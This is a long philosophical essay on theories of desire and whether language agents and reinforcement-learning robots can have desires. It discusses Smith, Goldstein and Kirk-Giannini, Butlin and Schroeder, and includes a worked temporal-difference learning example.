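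Something can have a disposition without showing it. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and John can want Janet's love while he is asleep. So the dispositional account allows for standing desires, such as Thomas's desire to go to the kitchen.

### Smith's defence

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defended the account by explaining direction of fit in terms of what beliefs and desires do. Suppose you see that the kettle is not boiling. If you believed that it was boiling, your belief will tend to disappear. If you wanted it to boil, your desire will tend to persist and to dispose you to make it boil, perhaps by pressing the switch. Smith then argued that nobody acts for a reason without a desire:

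1. Someone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. To be in a state that the world has to fit is to have a desire.
4. So someone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

Gregory can accept all four lines, because he thinks some beliefs are also desires. The argument therefore leaves open whether a desire must also be a belief about reasons. But if line 3 is right and Smith's description of such states is complete, a desire requires only persistence and a tendency to act. On that view, Setiya's smoker wants to finish the pack, and Radio Man wants the radios on.

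The pattern has exceptions. A father may go on believing that his son is honest after seeing him steal, and a man may stop wanting to play the violin once he hears how badly he plays. Smith claims only that beliefs tend to give way and desires tend to persist, which allows for both cases. Critics also doubt that a single notion of direction of fit can support every step of the argument.

### The double fault

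Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, which means missing both serves and losing the point. The belief makes him nervous, and his nervousness makes him serve that way. He is disposed to serve in a way he believes will make him double fault, but he doesn't want to double fault.

A dispositional theorist can reply that the player's disposition is too narrow. The player also believes that he would double fault if he hit both balls into the crowd, but he has no tendency to do that. If his serve lands in by luck, he doesn't look for another way to lose the point. John, by contrast, tries other things when cooking fails.

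This reply works for the ordinary nervous player, but a player could be so anxious that thinking of *any* way to double fault would make him do it. His disposition would be as broad as John's. To exclude him, the theorist has to add that the belief must guide the action by presenting it as a means to the outcome, not by causing panic. It is hard to explain this guidance without already assuming that the person wants the outcome.

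Language models may be prone to something similar, because they produce text by predicting it, so a prediction can make itself true. If a transcript shows an assistant making one arithmetic mistake after another, a model continuing it may add another just because such a transcript would probably go on that way. This wouldn't show that the model wants to get sums wrong. If it did, we would expect it to use other means too, such as altering a correct figure from a calculator.

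### Wanting what one cannot bring about

Some desires seem impossible to act on. A woman may want her brother to phone her unprompted, so anything she did to make him phone would defeat her purpose. Galen Strawson imagined a more extreme case, the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and can't act at all but have strong hopes about the weather.

The dispositional view can handle the woman's case because it concerns what she *would* do. If she came to believe that lighting a candle would make her brother think of phoning, she might light one. The Weather Watchers are harder to accommodate. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of the assumptions behind objections to the view. One idea from that work is that dispositions can be masked. A glass packed in foam won't break when you drop it, but it is still fragile. Perhaps being rooted to the ground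 masks a Weather Watcher's disposition to act in the same way. But we can unpack the glass and watch it break, whereas a creature that never had any capacity for action may have no disposition to mask.

A theorist could say that Weather Watchers only wish for sunshine, as Döring and Eker say we do with things we know we can't bring about. Alternatively, a theorist could count more kinds of disposition. A post on downes.ca (2024) sketches "liberal dispositionalism", which gives dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences the same standing as dispositions to behave. On this view, a Weather Watcher could want sunshine partly because it is disposed to keep thinking about the sky.

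Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think a language model with no tools can act enough to have beliefs and desires, even though it can only produce text and so might look like a Weather Watcher. They see no reason to deny that a human being who could act only by writing would have beliefs and desires.

### Checking language agents against the theories

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini ask whether language agents satisfy each of the leading theories of desire, without defending any one theory. Their example is the Smallville agent whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party.

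Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine representational theories, on which a desire is an internal state that represents what the agent wants and has the right effects. Jerry Fodor's version requires that the state has a meaning, which the world can match or fail to match, that it has causal powers, and that the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of it. The sentence about the party has a meaning, and its presence in the agent's memory changes what the agent does. We can also predict the agent's behaviour by thinking about what it wants and believes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have a "language of thought", Fodor's term for the medium in which a mind represents things, and that this language is English.

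The argument relies on Robert Stalnaker's version of the dispositional theory, which defines desire and belief together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. A single act fits many combinations of belief and desire, so we have to look at the whole pattern of behaviour. Someone who opens an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that it is raining, or she may want to show off the umbrella. The party agent's invitations and questions fit a desire for a party, because they were a good way to bring one about given what its memory recorded about the town.

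According to interpretive theories, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour. For example, a language agent's many conversations in one day may have little connecting them except the goal of holding a party. Dennett also requires that the attribution explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, so that thermometers don't count as having desires.

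Functional theories identify desire by its role in a larger system. David Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes of everyday psychology about belief, desire and action, and finding whatever states make them true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agents in Smallville have desires on this approach, because the designers built the agents' memories and goals to work roughly as the platitudes describe. They allow that a functional theory based on the science of human cognition might exclude the agents, because their internal workings differ so much from ours. A theory that ties desire to pleasure would also exclude them if they can't be conscious.

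This argument doesn't require the agent to see a party as good or to believe it has a reason to hold one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Scanlon and point out that the Smallville agents consult their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserves attention. But Scanlon's account was about attention to apparent *reasons*, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use only the part about attention. A defender of the guise of the good will reply that they have checked the agents against the wrong theories.

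The functional step is less independent of goodness than the others. Everyday psychology may well include the platitude that people usually see something good in what they want. If so, an agent that sees nothing good in a party must satisfy enough of the other platitudes to count as wanting it.

The argument also applies to much simpler systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on Stalnaker's theory a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. The robot that turns on radios could then want to turn them on. They are less confident about a language model that isn't part of an agent, because its desires may not be stable enough.

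### Butlin's two further conditions

Patrick Butlin questioned whether language agents are agents at all but concludes that many are, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of Sorbonne Université teaching slides on the dispute. On his criterion, an agent's outputs can be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. Such a system uses information about goals to change itself, so that it becomes more likely to do what serves those goals over several steps. An image classifier doesn't meet the criterion, nor does a device whose useful behaviour comes entirely from its designer's knowledge. Butlin treats a chatbot without further training as a borderline case. The Smallville agents qualify because they use memory and reflection to learn which actions are useful.

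Butlin denies that representing a goal is enough for desire. He thinks Radio Man's case shows that a desire must do more than combine with beliefs to produce action, and he proposes two further conditions.

One possible requirement for desire is that the agent uses the state in practical reasoning, so that its choices count as successes or failures according to whether they serve its objectives. A language model's original function is to predict text, and it is an open question whether it has also acquired the function of working out how to reach goals. An agent planning a party might send invitations because they will bring people to the party, or because people who plan parties in stories send invitations. To test which explanation is right, researchers could make early invitations useless, for example by having the guests forget every conversation overnight. An agent that reasons about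 how to reach its goal should then wait and invite people on the day of the party.

His other condition is that the agent acquires and revises its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. People drop goals that keep getting in the way of others, and they acquire new ones through their activities. The Smallville agents reflect on their memories but not on their goals, which the designers fixed. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, similarly holds that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent.

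A mechanism can be characteristic of agents without being necessary for every desire. A newborn's desire for milk doesn't come from reflection, and evolution fixed it much as a designer might. Butlin could say that the baby will soon learn from experience and reconcile its desires. But then a small change to Smallville might be enough. The program could prompt the language model each night to review the agent's goals and drop any that conflict. This would make the agent's goals behave more like ours, though it seems odd to say that the agent wanted nothing until its first review.

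To exclude compulsions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider Chris Heathwood's distinction between merely being disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way there from its basic goals, so an addict's craving or a habit would not count. But this doesn't exclude Radio Man, because his basic goal is what puzzles us. He may reason perfectly well from the goal of turning on a radio to the need for a key.

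Butlin responds to the case of Radio Man, who sees no point in what he does, by requiring that an agent reason about means and have goals that fit together. An agent could meet both conditions while seeing nothing good in any of its goals.

*Desire homuncularism* also requires more than a represented goal. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, has a complex model of the game, but on this view its goal of winning is "thin", like a thermostat's. The goals of language models may be thin too, because the models may lack caring that arises from many parts of a system. That lack might affect their moral standing, but on the dispositional account a thin goal can still be a desire.

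### Behaviour and what lies behind it

In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, Bradley (2025) replies that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents give reason to doubt that they have the mental states Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to them. Suppose, for example, that the party agent's memory records that a neighbour has moved away, but the agent still goes to his house to invite him, and does the same the next morning. People make such mistakes too, but if the agent made them often, its behaviour would no longer form the pattern that the dispositional and interpretive steps rely on.

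Architecture matters because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It would seem intelligent without reasoning. If a language agent worked like this, the sentence about the party would only help it find the right stored response.

There is evidence that neural networks can do more than look things up. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we use on a clock face. It first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. With more training, it learned a general method and then discarded what it had memorised. Another network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The experimenters left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out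 of the training data, and the network played those games just as well. A separate program could tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

So training can produce a general method or a model of a situation. But these networks each learned one narrow task, and neither result shows that the language model in Smallville works out how to bring about a party. Bradley's doubts about architecture therefore remain reasonable until researchers study how such an agent plans.

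### Are the plans stable enough?

Goldstein is more cautious in his paper with Benjamin Levinstein, which mainly concerns chatbots. They argue that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act. Their main worry is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means.

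Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence in experiments with games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had previously played the responder, while GPT-4's offers did not change. Goldstein and Levinstein think such behaviour suggests an ability to use game theory with other agents. But it might also be an example of the instability that worries them, because the earlier round is part of the text the model is continuing.

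Coding agents provide better evidence. They can divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein raise complications. The user sets the goal, each session starts without memory of the last, and training may produce only shallow tendencies. These tendencies also come from several sources, including pre-training, later training and the user's instructions, and may not form a single set of goals.

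Some of these complications are more serious than others. People get many of their goals from employers and parents, and a goal that began as someone else's request can become their own. Someone with severe amnesia can still want lunch. But if an agent's tendencies conflict so much that a trivial rewording changes which one it acts on, even a dispositional theorist should hesitate to say that it wants either outcome.

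Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation may produce a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This fits the dispositional account well, provided that behaviour *within* each conversation is stable. A chess-playing agent, for example, should keep trying to win even if its opponent changes the subject or presents the board in a different notation.

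Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour. But almost any polite answer could count as an attempt to please. The hypothesis would be more informative if it predicted what a model does when pleasing the user requires something unusual, such as a blunt refusal to a user who has asked for bluntness.

### Testing across contexts

Some researchers look for desires inside a network by finding an internal state and checking whether it has the features typical of desires. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this method often can't rule out other explanations. In their example, which is about belief, a person can *accept* something for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept in court that her client is innocent. Acceptance and belief can guide the same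 actions, so to tell them apart we have to see what happens when the evidence or the practical stakes change. A program that reads a network's internal activity on a fixed set of sentences can't easily show this.

They compare the problem to research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They learned only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce narrower signals, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

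Friedman and Duede therefore propose varying a model's circumstances and recording what it does. Researchers could change its training or standing instructions, the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. Experiments that compare what a model ranks highly with what it then does are a first step toward this.

Friedman and Duede's proposal suits the dispositional account, because a disposition concerns what something would do in many circumstances. It also helps with the double fault, since a wider test would include the option of hitting the ball into the crowd. But it may not identify the player who faults whenever he thinks of faulting. To learn that panic causes his behaviour, we would need to know something about what happens inside him. Friedman and Duede accept that internal evidence is useful, but doubt that it supplies most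 of the explanation. They also think their method can largely set aside whether models have mental states, so it could predict an agent's behaviour without telling us whether the agent wants anything.

They also discuss a list of eight features that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use to argue that language models have desires. The list comes from the holistic theory of desire, and believing that the desired thing is good is only one of the features.

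### "Goal: book the venue"

Suppose a group of former pupils use a language agent to organise a school reunion. Its memory file contains the line "Goal: book the venue". Every few minutes a program copies the file and any new emails into a prompt, asks a language model what to do next, and carries out the model's answer. The agent writes to the town hall, learns that the hall is already booked, tries a church hall, and resubmits the booking form when the first attempt fails.

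On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, the line "book the venue" in the agent's file is a desire, but only because of how the system uses it. Suppose a programming mistake makes the system add "Avoid the following" above every goal when it copies the file. The agent now turns down every hall it is offered. On the dispositional account, it wants the venue to stay unbooked, although its file still reads "book the venue". Investigators therefore can't find out what an agent wants just by reading its file.

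The line might instead be an instruction. A hotel porter who takes a suitcase to room 12 may not care whether it gets there, because he only wants to do his job. Training may likewise have disposed the model to follow whatever instructions it is given. The agent would then still want something on the dispositional account, but its lasting desire would be to follow instructions, and it would want to book the venue only as a means of doing so.

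These two desires would sometimes lead to different behaviour. If one of the former pupils books the town hall herself, an agent that wants the reunion to have a venue can stop, whereas one that wants to carry out its instruction to the letter might book a second hall. Or suppose the agent reads that someone will delete the line tomorrow. It should hurry to book a venue today if it wants the reunion to have one, but it has no need to hurry if it only wants to follow its instructions, because tomorrow there will be no instruction to follow. Deleting the line without warning would be a poor test, because on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that would also delete the desire.

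The model might also be telling a story about an organiser, with the line in the file as part of the script. Suppose the file reads like a farce in which absurd accidents have already ruined three bookings. A fourth accident may be the most fitting continuation. If the agent sends the deposit to the wrong address, and fails like this more often when its file reads like a farce, the story explains the failure, much as nerves explain the double fault. If it books the hall whatever the style of the file, the goal has real control over what it does.

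Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that fictional characters have desires. They compare a character to a marionette, whose every movement depends on what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. On their proposal, something has beliefs and desires only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to anyone else's mental states about that behaviour. The reunion agent seems to meet this condition, because no programmer thought about its emails in advance. But if the language model works out what the organiser would write and then writes it, the model looks rather like a novelist writing a character.

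They could answer that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. That comparison is awkward for Smallville, where one model chose the actions of all 25 inhabitants. A paper listed on Butlin's PhilPeople page discusses which of the entities associated with a language model, if any, we should regard as minds. Its strongest candidates are a virtual instance of the model, and an instance or the model itself combined with a persona. If a persona can be part of what has the mind, then a goal can belong to a character and still be a real desire. The organiser is a character too, but unlike Hamlet it can pursue its goal by sending emails and paying deposits.

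Suppose the agent learns from an email that the reunion is off, but nobody changes the file. One version of the agent keeps looking for a hall, while another stops and asks whether it should remove the goal. On the dispositional account, both versions wanted to book a hall. On Gregory's view, only the version that stopped could have wanted to, because its state responded to whether there was any point in booking. But it may have stopped only because it wanted a successful reunion and a hall was no longer a means to one. To learn whether it saw any point in the reunion itself, investigators would have to find out whether anything could persuade it that the reunion was not worth holding.

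## Desire as reward-driven learning, and what a value estimate represents

The reunion agent has a goal because somebody typed one into its memory file. The robot that turns on radios has no such file, and it looks for radios because its engineers rewarded it each time it turned one on. Some philosophers think this kind of learning is what desire consists in, not just a way of acquiring desires.

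In an example from Butlin's *Machine learning, functions and goals*, a bird tries some red pellets, finds them palatable and learns to peck at red pellets. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a creature's desires determine which outcomes it can learn from in this way. If the bird wants food, eating red pellets will strengthen its tendency to peck at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske did not develop this idea into a complete theory of desire.

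Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in a technical sense. Tan explains this sense in *Can machines have desires?* by separating three things that usually happen together. A child who gets a gold star for cleaning the classroom becomes more likely to help again, and she feels pleased. Her brain also produces a learning signal, which strengthens the dispositions that led her to clean. On Schroeder's view, only the learning signal makes the star a reward for her, and the other two are its usual effects.

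The child can want the star even if it doesn't seem good to her and she doesn't believe she has a reason to want it. But on this theory, not every disposition to act is a desire. Radio Man's disposition to turn on radios would be a desire only if representing a radio as on also drove learning in him.

The theory can also explain why a desire's effects vary while its strength stays the same. A father may be less likely to act for his daughter's welfare when he is sleepy, though he wants it just as much. The thought of a dog biting her may upset him more than the thought of her catching chickenpox, even if he considers them equally harmful. On this theory, the strength of his desire depends on how much learning its apparent satisfaction would cause, so that strength can stay constant while the desire's effects on action and feeling change.

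### The evidence from dopamine

Schroeder and Arpaly compare their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. People recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists found out what it was made of. Similarly, we recognise desires by their effects on action, feeling and attention, and Schroeder thinks neuroscience has revealed that the common cause of these effects is the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine to many other regions.

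In the mid-1990s, researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely matches the machine learning method called temporal difference learning. As Haas explains, the neurons respond when things turn out better or worse than expected. An experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001), which Tan describes, suggests that dopamine causes learning rather than just accompanying it. The researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine-releasing areas. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised itself to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there.

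Schroeder holds that the reward system is one cause of pleasure. Carolyn Morillo took the release of dopamine to be pleasure itself, and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the reward system, and rats that have lost the system can still enjoy tastes, which favours Schroeder's view.

The evidence less clearly supports the claim that learning is the essence of desire. According to Schroeder, strong desires produce powerful reward signals, which strongly affect the motor striatum, a region that influences movement. So the same signal moves a person now and, through learning, changes what she will do later. A dispositional theorist can say that the first effect is what matters for desire and that the learning is a by-product. Evidence that dopamine has both effects does not settle which one is essential to desire.

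Addiction makes the choice harder. A reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so desires for them can grow uncontrollably. On the reward-based theory, a mother who neglects her son for heroin may want heroin more than she wants him to be well. This may be true of some addicts, but the drug might instead have given her a habit stronger than her desire, in which case the learning signal is a poor measure of what she wants. Arpaly and Schroeder recognise that addiction challenges their account.

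### Wanting sunshine without moving or feeling

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers can't act, but they have feelings about the weather. Suppose we take away their feelings too. Such a creature can still represent the weather, and whenever it represents sunshine, a learning signal strengthens the processing that came just before. Over time it gets better at noticing that the clouds are thinning, much as the rats got better at processing the tone.

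On Schroeder's theory, this creature can want sunshine. But it is never pleased when the sun comes out or disappointed when it rains, and it has no tendency to do anything about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites several critics who find it hard to believe that such a creature has a desire.

Schroeder can reply that our ordinary ideas of what desire is may be wrong. Steam looks nothing like the water in a glass, but it is the same substance. Perhaps the creature has a desire without its familiar effects.

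This reply assumes that "desire", like "water", names something with a hidden nature. The word may instead work like "clock". If every clock in a village contains the same kind of spring, the spring explains why their hands move and their bells ring. But a spring on its own is not a clock, and a digital clock needs no spring. If desire is like this, the reward system may be how human brains produce desires without being what makes something a desire.

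The comparison with water also makes the theory hard to apply to machines, because if desires were brain states in the strict way that water is H₂O, no computer could have one. Tan avoids this by saying that the learning signal matters, however a system produces it, and concludes that some reinforcement learning programs can plausibly have desires. But once we set aside the biology, we have to decide which features of the human system are essential to desire, and we can't use neuroscience alone to justify including the learning but not the tendency to act.

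### Two runs to the radio

A very small version of the robot's world shows how a learning signal works. The robot starts in the hall, moves to a place beside the radio and presses the switch. Pressing the switch gives it a reward of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else gives it any reward. For each of the two places, the robot stores a value estimate, which starts at 0. Each time it acts, the robot revises the estimate for the place it was in:

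*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the place where the robot acted and *s*′ is where it ended up. *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are its current estimates for those places, and *r* is the reward it has just received. The discount γ is 0.9. The learning rate α, which determines how far the estimate moves each time, is 0.5. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old estimate. Once the robot has pressed the switch, no more reward can follow, so *V*(*s*′) is 0.

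The expression in brackets is the temporal difference error. Haas illustrates it with a weather forecast. Suppose that on Monday you predict a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday you put it at 60%. You can learn from this before Saturday by lowering Monday's prediction towards Tuesday's. With no discounting and a learning rate of 0.5, you would lower it to 75%.

On its first run, the robot receives no reward for leaving the hall and arrives beside the radio, where the estimate is still 0, so the hall's estimate stays at 0. Pressing the switch then raises the estimate beside the radio by 0.5 × (1 − 0), to 0.5. On the second run, the robot leaves the hall for a place whose estimate is now 0.5, so the hall's estimate rises by 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0), to 0.225. Pressing the switch again raises the estimate beside the radio by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), to 0.75.

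| | Hall | Beside the radio |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first run | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the second run | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After the third run | 0.45 | 0.875 |

With more runs, the estimates approach 0.9 and 1. Butlin describes the process as passing credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it. The hall itself never brings reward, but the robot comes to value it because the radio is one step away.

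As the estimates become accurate, the errors shrink towards 0. A fully trained robot would therefore learn almost nothing from turning on the radio, because the reward is what it predicted. Schroeder's theory should not imply that the robot stops wanting the radio on once it has learned how to turn it on. To avoid this, Schroeder has to hold that the robot would still learn from the outcome if it were unexpected, and that this disposition is enough for desire.

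### Whose reward is it?

On Schroeder's theory, to desire an outcome, a creature must use its own representation of that outcome to drive its learning. The robot might not do this. Suppose a technician watches the robot through a camera and sends a reward of 1 when the radio comes on. The robot's estimates will change exactly as in the table, but it is the technician who represents the radio as being on, and the robot may never do so.

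A robot that detects the radio with its own microphone and calculates the reward itself comes closer to satisfying the definition. It is also more like an animal. Haas points out that animals don't receive points from their environment as video game players do, so an animal's brain has to assign rewards to its own sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace. How brains do this is still debated.

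Even then, it may be unclear what the robot wants. If its microphone also responds to a humming fridge, the robot may learn to stand beside the fridge. We could say that it wants the radio on and has made a mistake, or that it only ever wanted a certain sound. Tan appeals to teleosemantics, the theory that what a state represents depends on its function. If the microphone's function is to detect radios, the robot beside the fridge has made a mistake. But that function might come from the engineers' purposes, which the robot may not share.

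*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines when maximising reward can capture all that we mean by goals and purposes. It covers both goals that are the agent's own desires and goals that belong to its designer. We therefore can't infer from an agent's maximising reward whether the goals are its own or its designer's.

### Does the estimate represent the radio as good?

Value estimates resemble judgements about what is good in that they rank options, guide choices and can be wrong. Suppose the robot could also go from the hall to a fan, where pressing the switch brings a reward of 0.2. After enough training, it will value going to the radio at 0.9 and going to the fan at 0.18, so it will choose the radio. If somebody unplugs the radio after the second run, the robot's estimate of 0.75 beside the radio will be wrong, and it will fall to 0.375 when the robot presses the switch and gets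 no reward.

The field's vocabulary also suggests evaluation. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that the reinforcers driving this learning indicate "how good or bad something is".

A value estimate is accurate if it correctly predicts reward, whether or not the rewarded outcome is good. Suppose two robots in different houses get the same rewards for turning on a radio, which warns a family of floods in one house and wakes a sick child in the other. Both robots come to value the hall at 0.9, and both estimates are correct. If the engineers had instead rewarded a robot for smashing the radio, an estimate of 0.9 could have been just as accurate.

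A defender of the guise of the good might reply that reward determines what is good *for the robot*, so a prediction of reward is a prediction of something good. But then turning on the radio is good only because training made it the robot's aim, and the guise of the good would be trivially true of the robot, as it is in Hobbes's version. If something can be good for a machine independently of its aims, the robot's reward may not track it.

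It is also unclear how much the accuracy of a value estimate matters. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue that we should judge representations in reinforcement learning by whether they help to maximise reward, not by whether they describe the world accurately. If both of the robot's estimates in the hall were ten times too small, at 0.09 and 0.018, they would be bad predictions, but they would still lead the robot to the better choice, the radio. Rusanen and colleagues also note that two agents can have different reward functions in the same physical world without either function being more "veridical". By contrast, people who disagree about whether something is good usually think at least one of them is mistaken.

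Another difference is that the robot's learning can't correct its reward. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes an agent that gets a reward of 10 for reaching cheese and nothing for reaching grapes. The agent can learn better routes to the cheese, but it can't learn that grapes are more worth having. Sripada argues that the agent's learning takes the reward function for granted, as we take for granted the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs. He contrasts this with a person's starting beliefs, which evidence can correct.

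A fixed source of reward doesn't show that value estimates can't be evaluations, because Sripada thinks people may be reinforcement learners too. People may have an innate taste for company and displays of athletic skill, which may lead someone to become attached to the Detroit Lions football team. If people are built like this and still see things as good, a fixed source of reward doesn't prevent that. But we would still need to show that a person's value estimates are what make things seem good to her. The robot's table contains predictions of reward that guide its choices, and these are enough to explain what it does.

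### Values inside a language model

Researchers have found something like value estimates in language models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well when it used less than 1% of the neurons, and it could predict this before the model began its answer. Other neurons tracked changes in the chance of success. In one example, their activity peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a logical error.

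Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems, averaged over four layers, fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Factual recall stayed about the same in the layer where they also tested it. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose might overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations.

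Even if the neurons do what their name suggests, they may represent only how likely the answer is to be correct. A student can know she will probably pass an exam without caring whether she does. Researchers could ask the model to give a wrong answer on purpose and check whether the neurons then track the chance of being correct or the chance of doing what the user asked. If they track the chance of doing what the user asked, they are closer to value estimates, but whether success seems good to the model would remain an open question.

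### Valuing without judging

Schroeder's theory covers only intrinsic desires, so it can explain wanting to drink coffee but not wanting to grind the beans to make it. On Haas's "valuational" theory, wanting something means assigning it either reward or expected value, so after its second run the robot could want to be in the hall as well as to turn on the radio.

This covers more desires, but mere signs of reward also have expected value. Suppose a green light in the hall comes on when the radio has power. The robot will value the hall more when the light is on, although the light does nothing to make the radio work. On Haas's theory, the robot seems to want the light on. A person in its place might be glad to see the light without wanting it as a means to anything, so an account of instrumental desire needs to distinguish signs from means.

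Although Haas's theory uses the language of value, it doesn't support the guise of the good. Part of the agent's mind assigns the value, and the process is "subpersonal", which means the agent need not judge or notice anything. Part of someone's mind could assign a high value to coffee even though coffee doesn't seem good to her at all.

Valuation might still affect how things appear. When experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see first one image and then the other. Haas reports that people are more likely to see an image that has been paired with a reward, and less likely to see one paired with a punishment. But seeing the house more often is different from the house seeming good, which is what an appearance of value requires.

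### Goals that come from a history of learning

Butlin explains how a system can have goals by looking at its history. On his view, training can give part of a machine a function, as evolution gave the heart its function, but a goal requires more. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned by comparing each answer with the correct label. Its answers had no effect on the next image, so it never had to take such effects into account.

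A system that learned by reinforcement to play Atari games did have to take account of such effects, because a move might score no points and still be necessary for a high score later. Butlin holds that a system has a goal if it learns to produce its outputs because of what they contribute to reward over a whole series of interactions. This gives us a standard by which the radio robot succeeds or fails, even if turning on radios doesn't seem good to it. He adds that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

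Suppose engineers record the robot's movements and train a second robot to copy them. The copy walks to the radio and presses the switch just as the original does. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training rewarded only matching the recordings, regardless of what the movements achieved. Schroeder's theory also gives no reason to say that the copy wants the radio on, because its learning never depended on whether the radio was on. A dispositional theorist would first test whether the copy looks for another route when somebody blocks its path.

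### Stored values and looking ahead

The robot in the table has no map of the house. Suppose it stores a value for walking from the hall to the radio, and long training has brought this value to 0.9. Engineers then break the radio, carry the robot to it and let it press the switch ten times without reward. Its estimate beside the radio falls from 1 to about 0.001. But its stored value for walking there is still 0.9, so when the engineers return it to the hall, it sets off for the radio again. After that trip, the value falls only to about 0.45.

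A robot with a model of its world would instead store what each action leads to and what reward to expect from the result. It would use this to work out the value of walking to the radio when it needs to choose. Having learned that the switch no longer brings reward, it would stay in the hall. Butlin counts both robots as agents because learning has made them sensitive to the later effects of their actions.

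Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, links looking ahead with a model to acting for reasons, and the two robots show why. The fact that walking leads to the radio helps explain both robots' behaviour, but only the robot with a model represents this fact and uses it to choose. The other robot walks because walking worked in the past.

The robot with a model still has no reason for its final aim. It can represent walking as a way to turn on the radio, but it represents turning on the radio only as an outcome that brings a reward of 1. So an agent that looks ahead may act for motivating reasons in a limited sense, without taking anything to be a normative reason.

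### When the learning stops

Engineers often train a system until it performs well enough and then fix its settings. Butlin thinks a system can remain an agent after this, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. This case is harder for the reward-based account of desire, which defines desire by what drives learning. Suppose the engineers turn off the robot's learning at midnight. At 12:01 it walks to the radio exactly as it did at 11:59, using the same estimates. On a strict reading of Schroeder's theory, it wanted the radio on before midnight but not after.

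The same problem arises for people. Suppose a drug stops a woman from learning from rewards for an hour but doesn't otherwise affect what she does or feels. She says she is thirsty, goes to the kitchen and drinks a glass of water with relief. It is hard to believe she didn't want the water. Her case suggests that driving learning may not be necessary for desire, just as the creature that learned about sunshine suggested it may not be sufficient.

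Schroeder could say that the woman's brain still produces the learning signal and that the drug only stops it from changing anything. In the robot's update rule, this would be like setting α to 0. The robot would still calculate an error when the radio failed to come on, but its estimates would stay the same. On this version of the theory, the robot could keep its desire after midnight. But engineers may remove the reward calculation when they deploy a system, which leaves no learning signal.

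Another option is to make desire depend on what drove learning in the past. The trained robot would then still want the radio on, while the robot that copied its movements would not. But this changes the theory, because a state's history would make it a desire even if it could no longer drive learning. Haas's theory needs no such change, because the robot still assigns expected value to its options as long as it uses its stored estimates.

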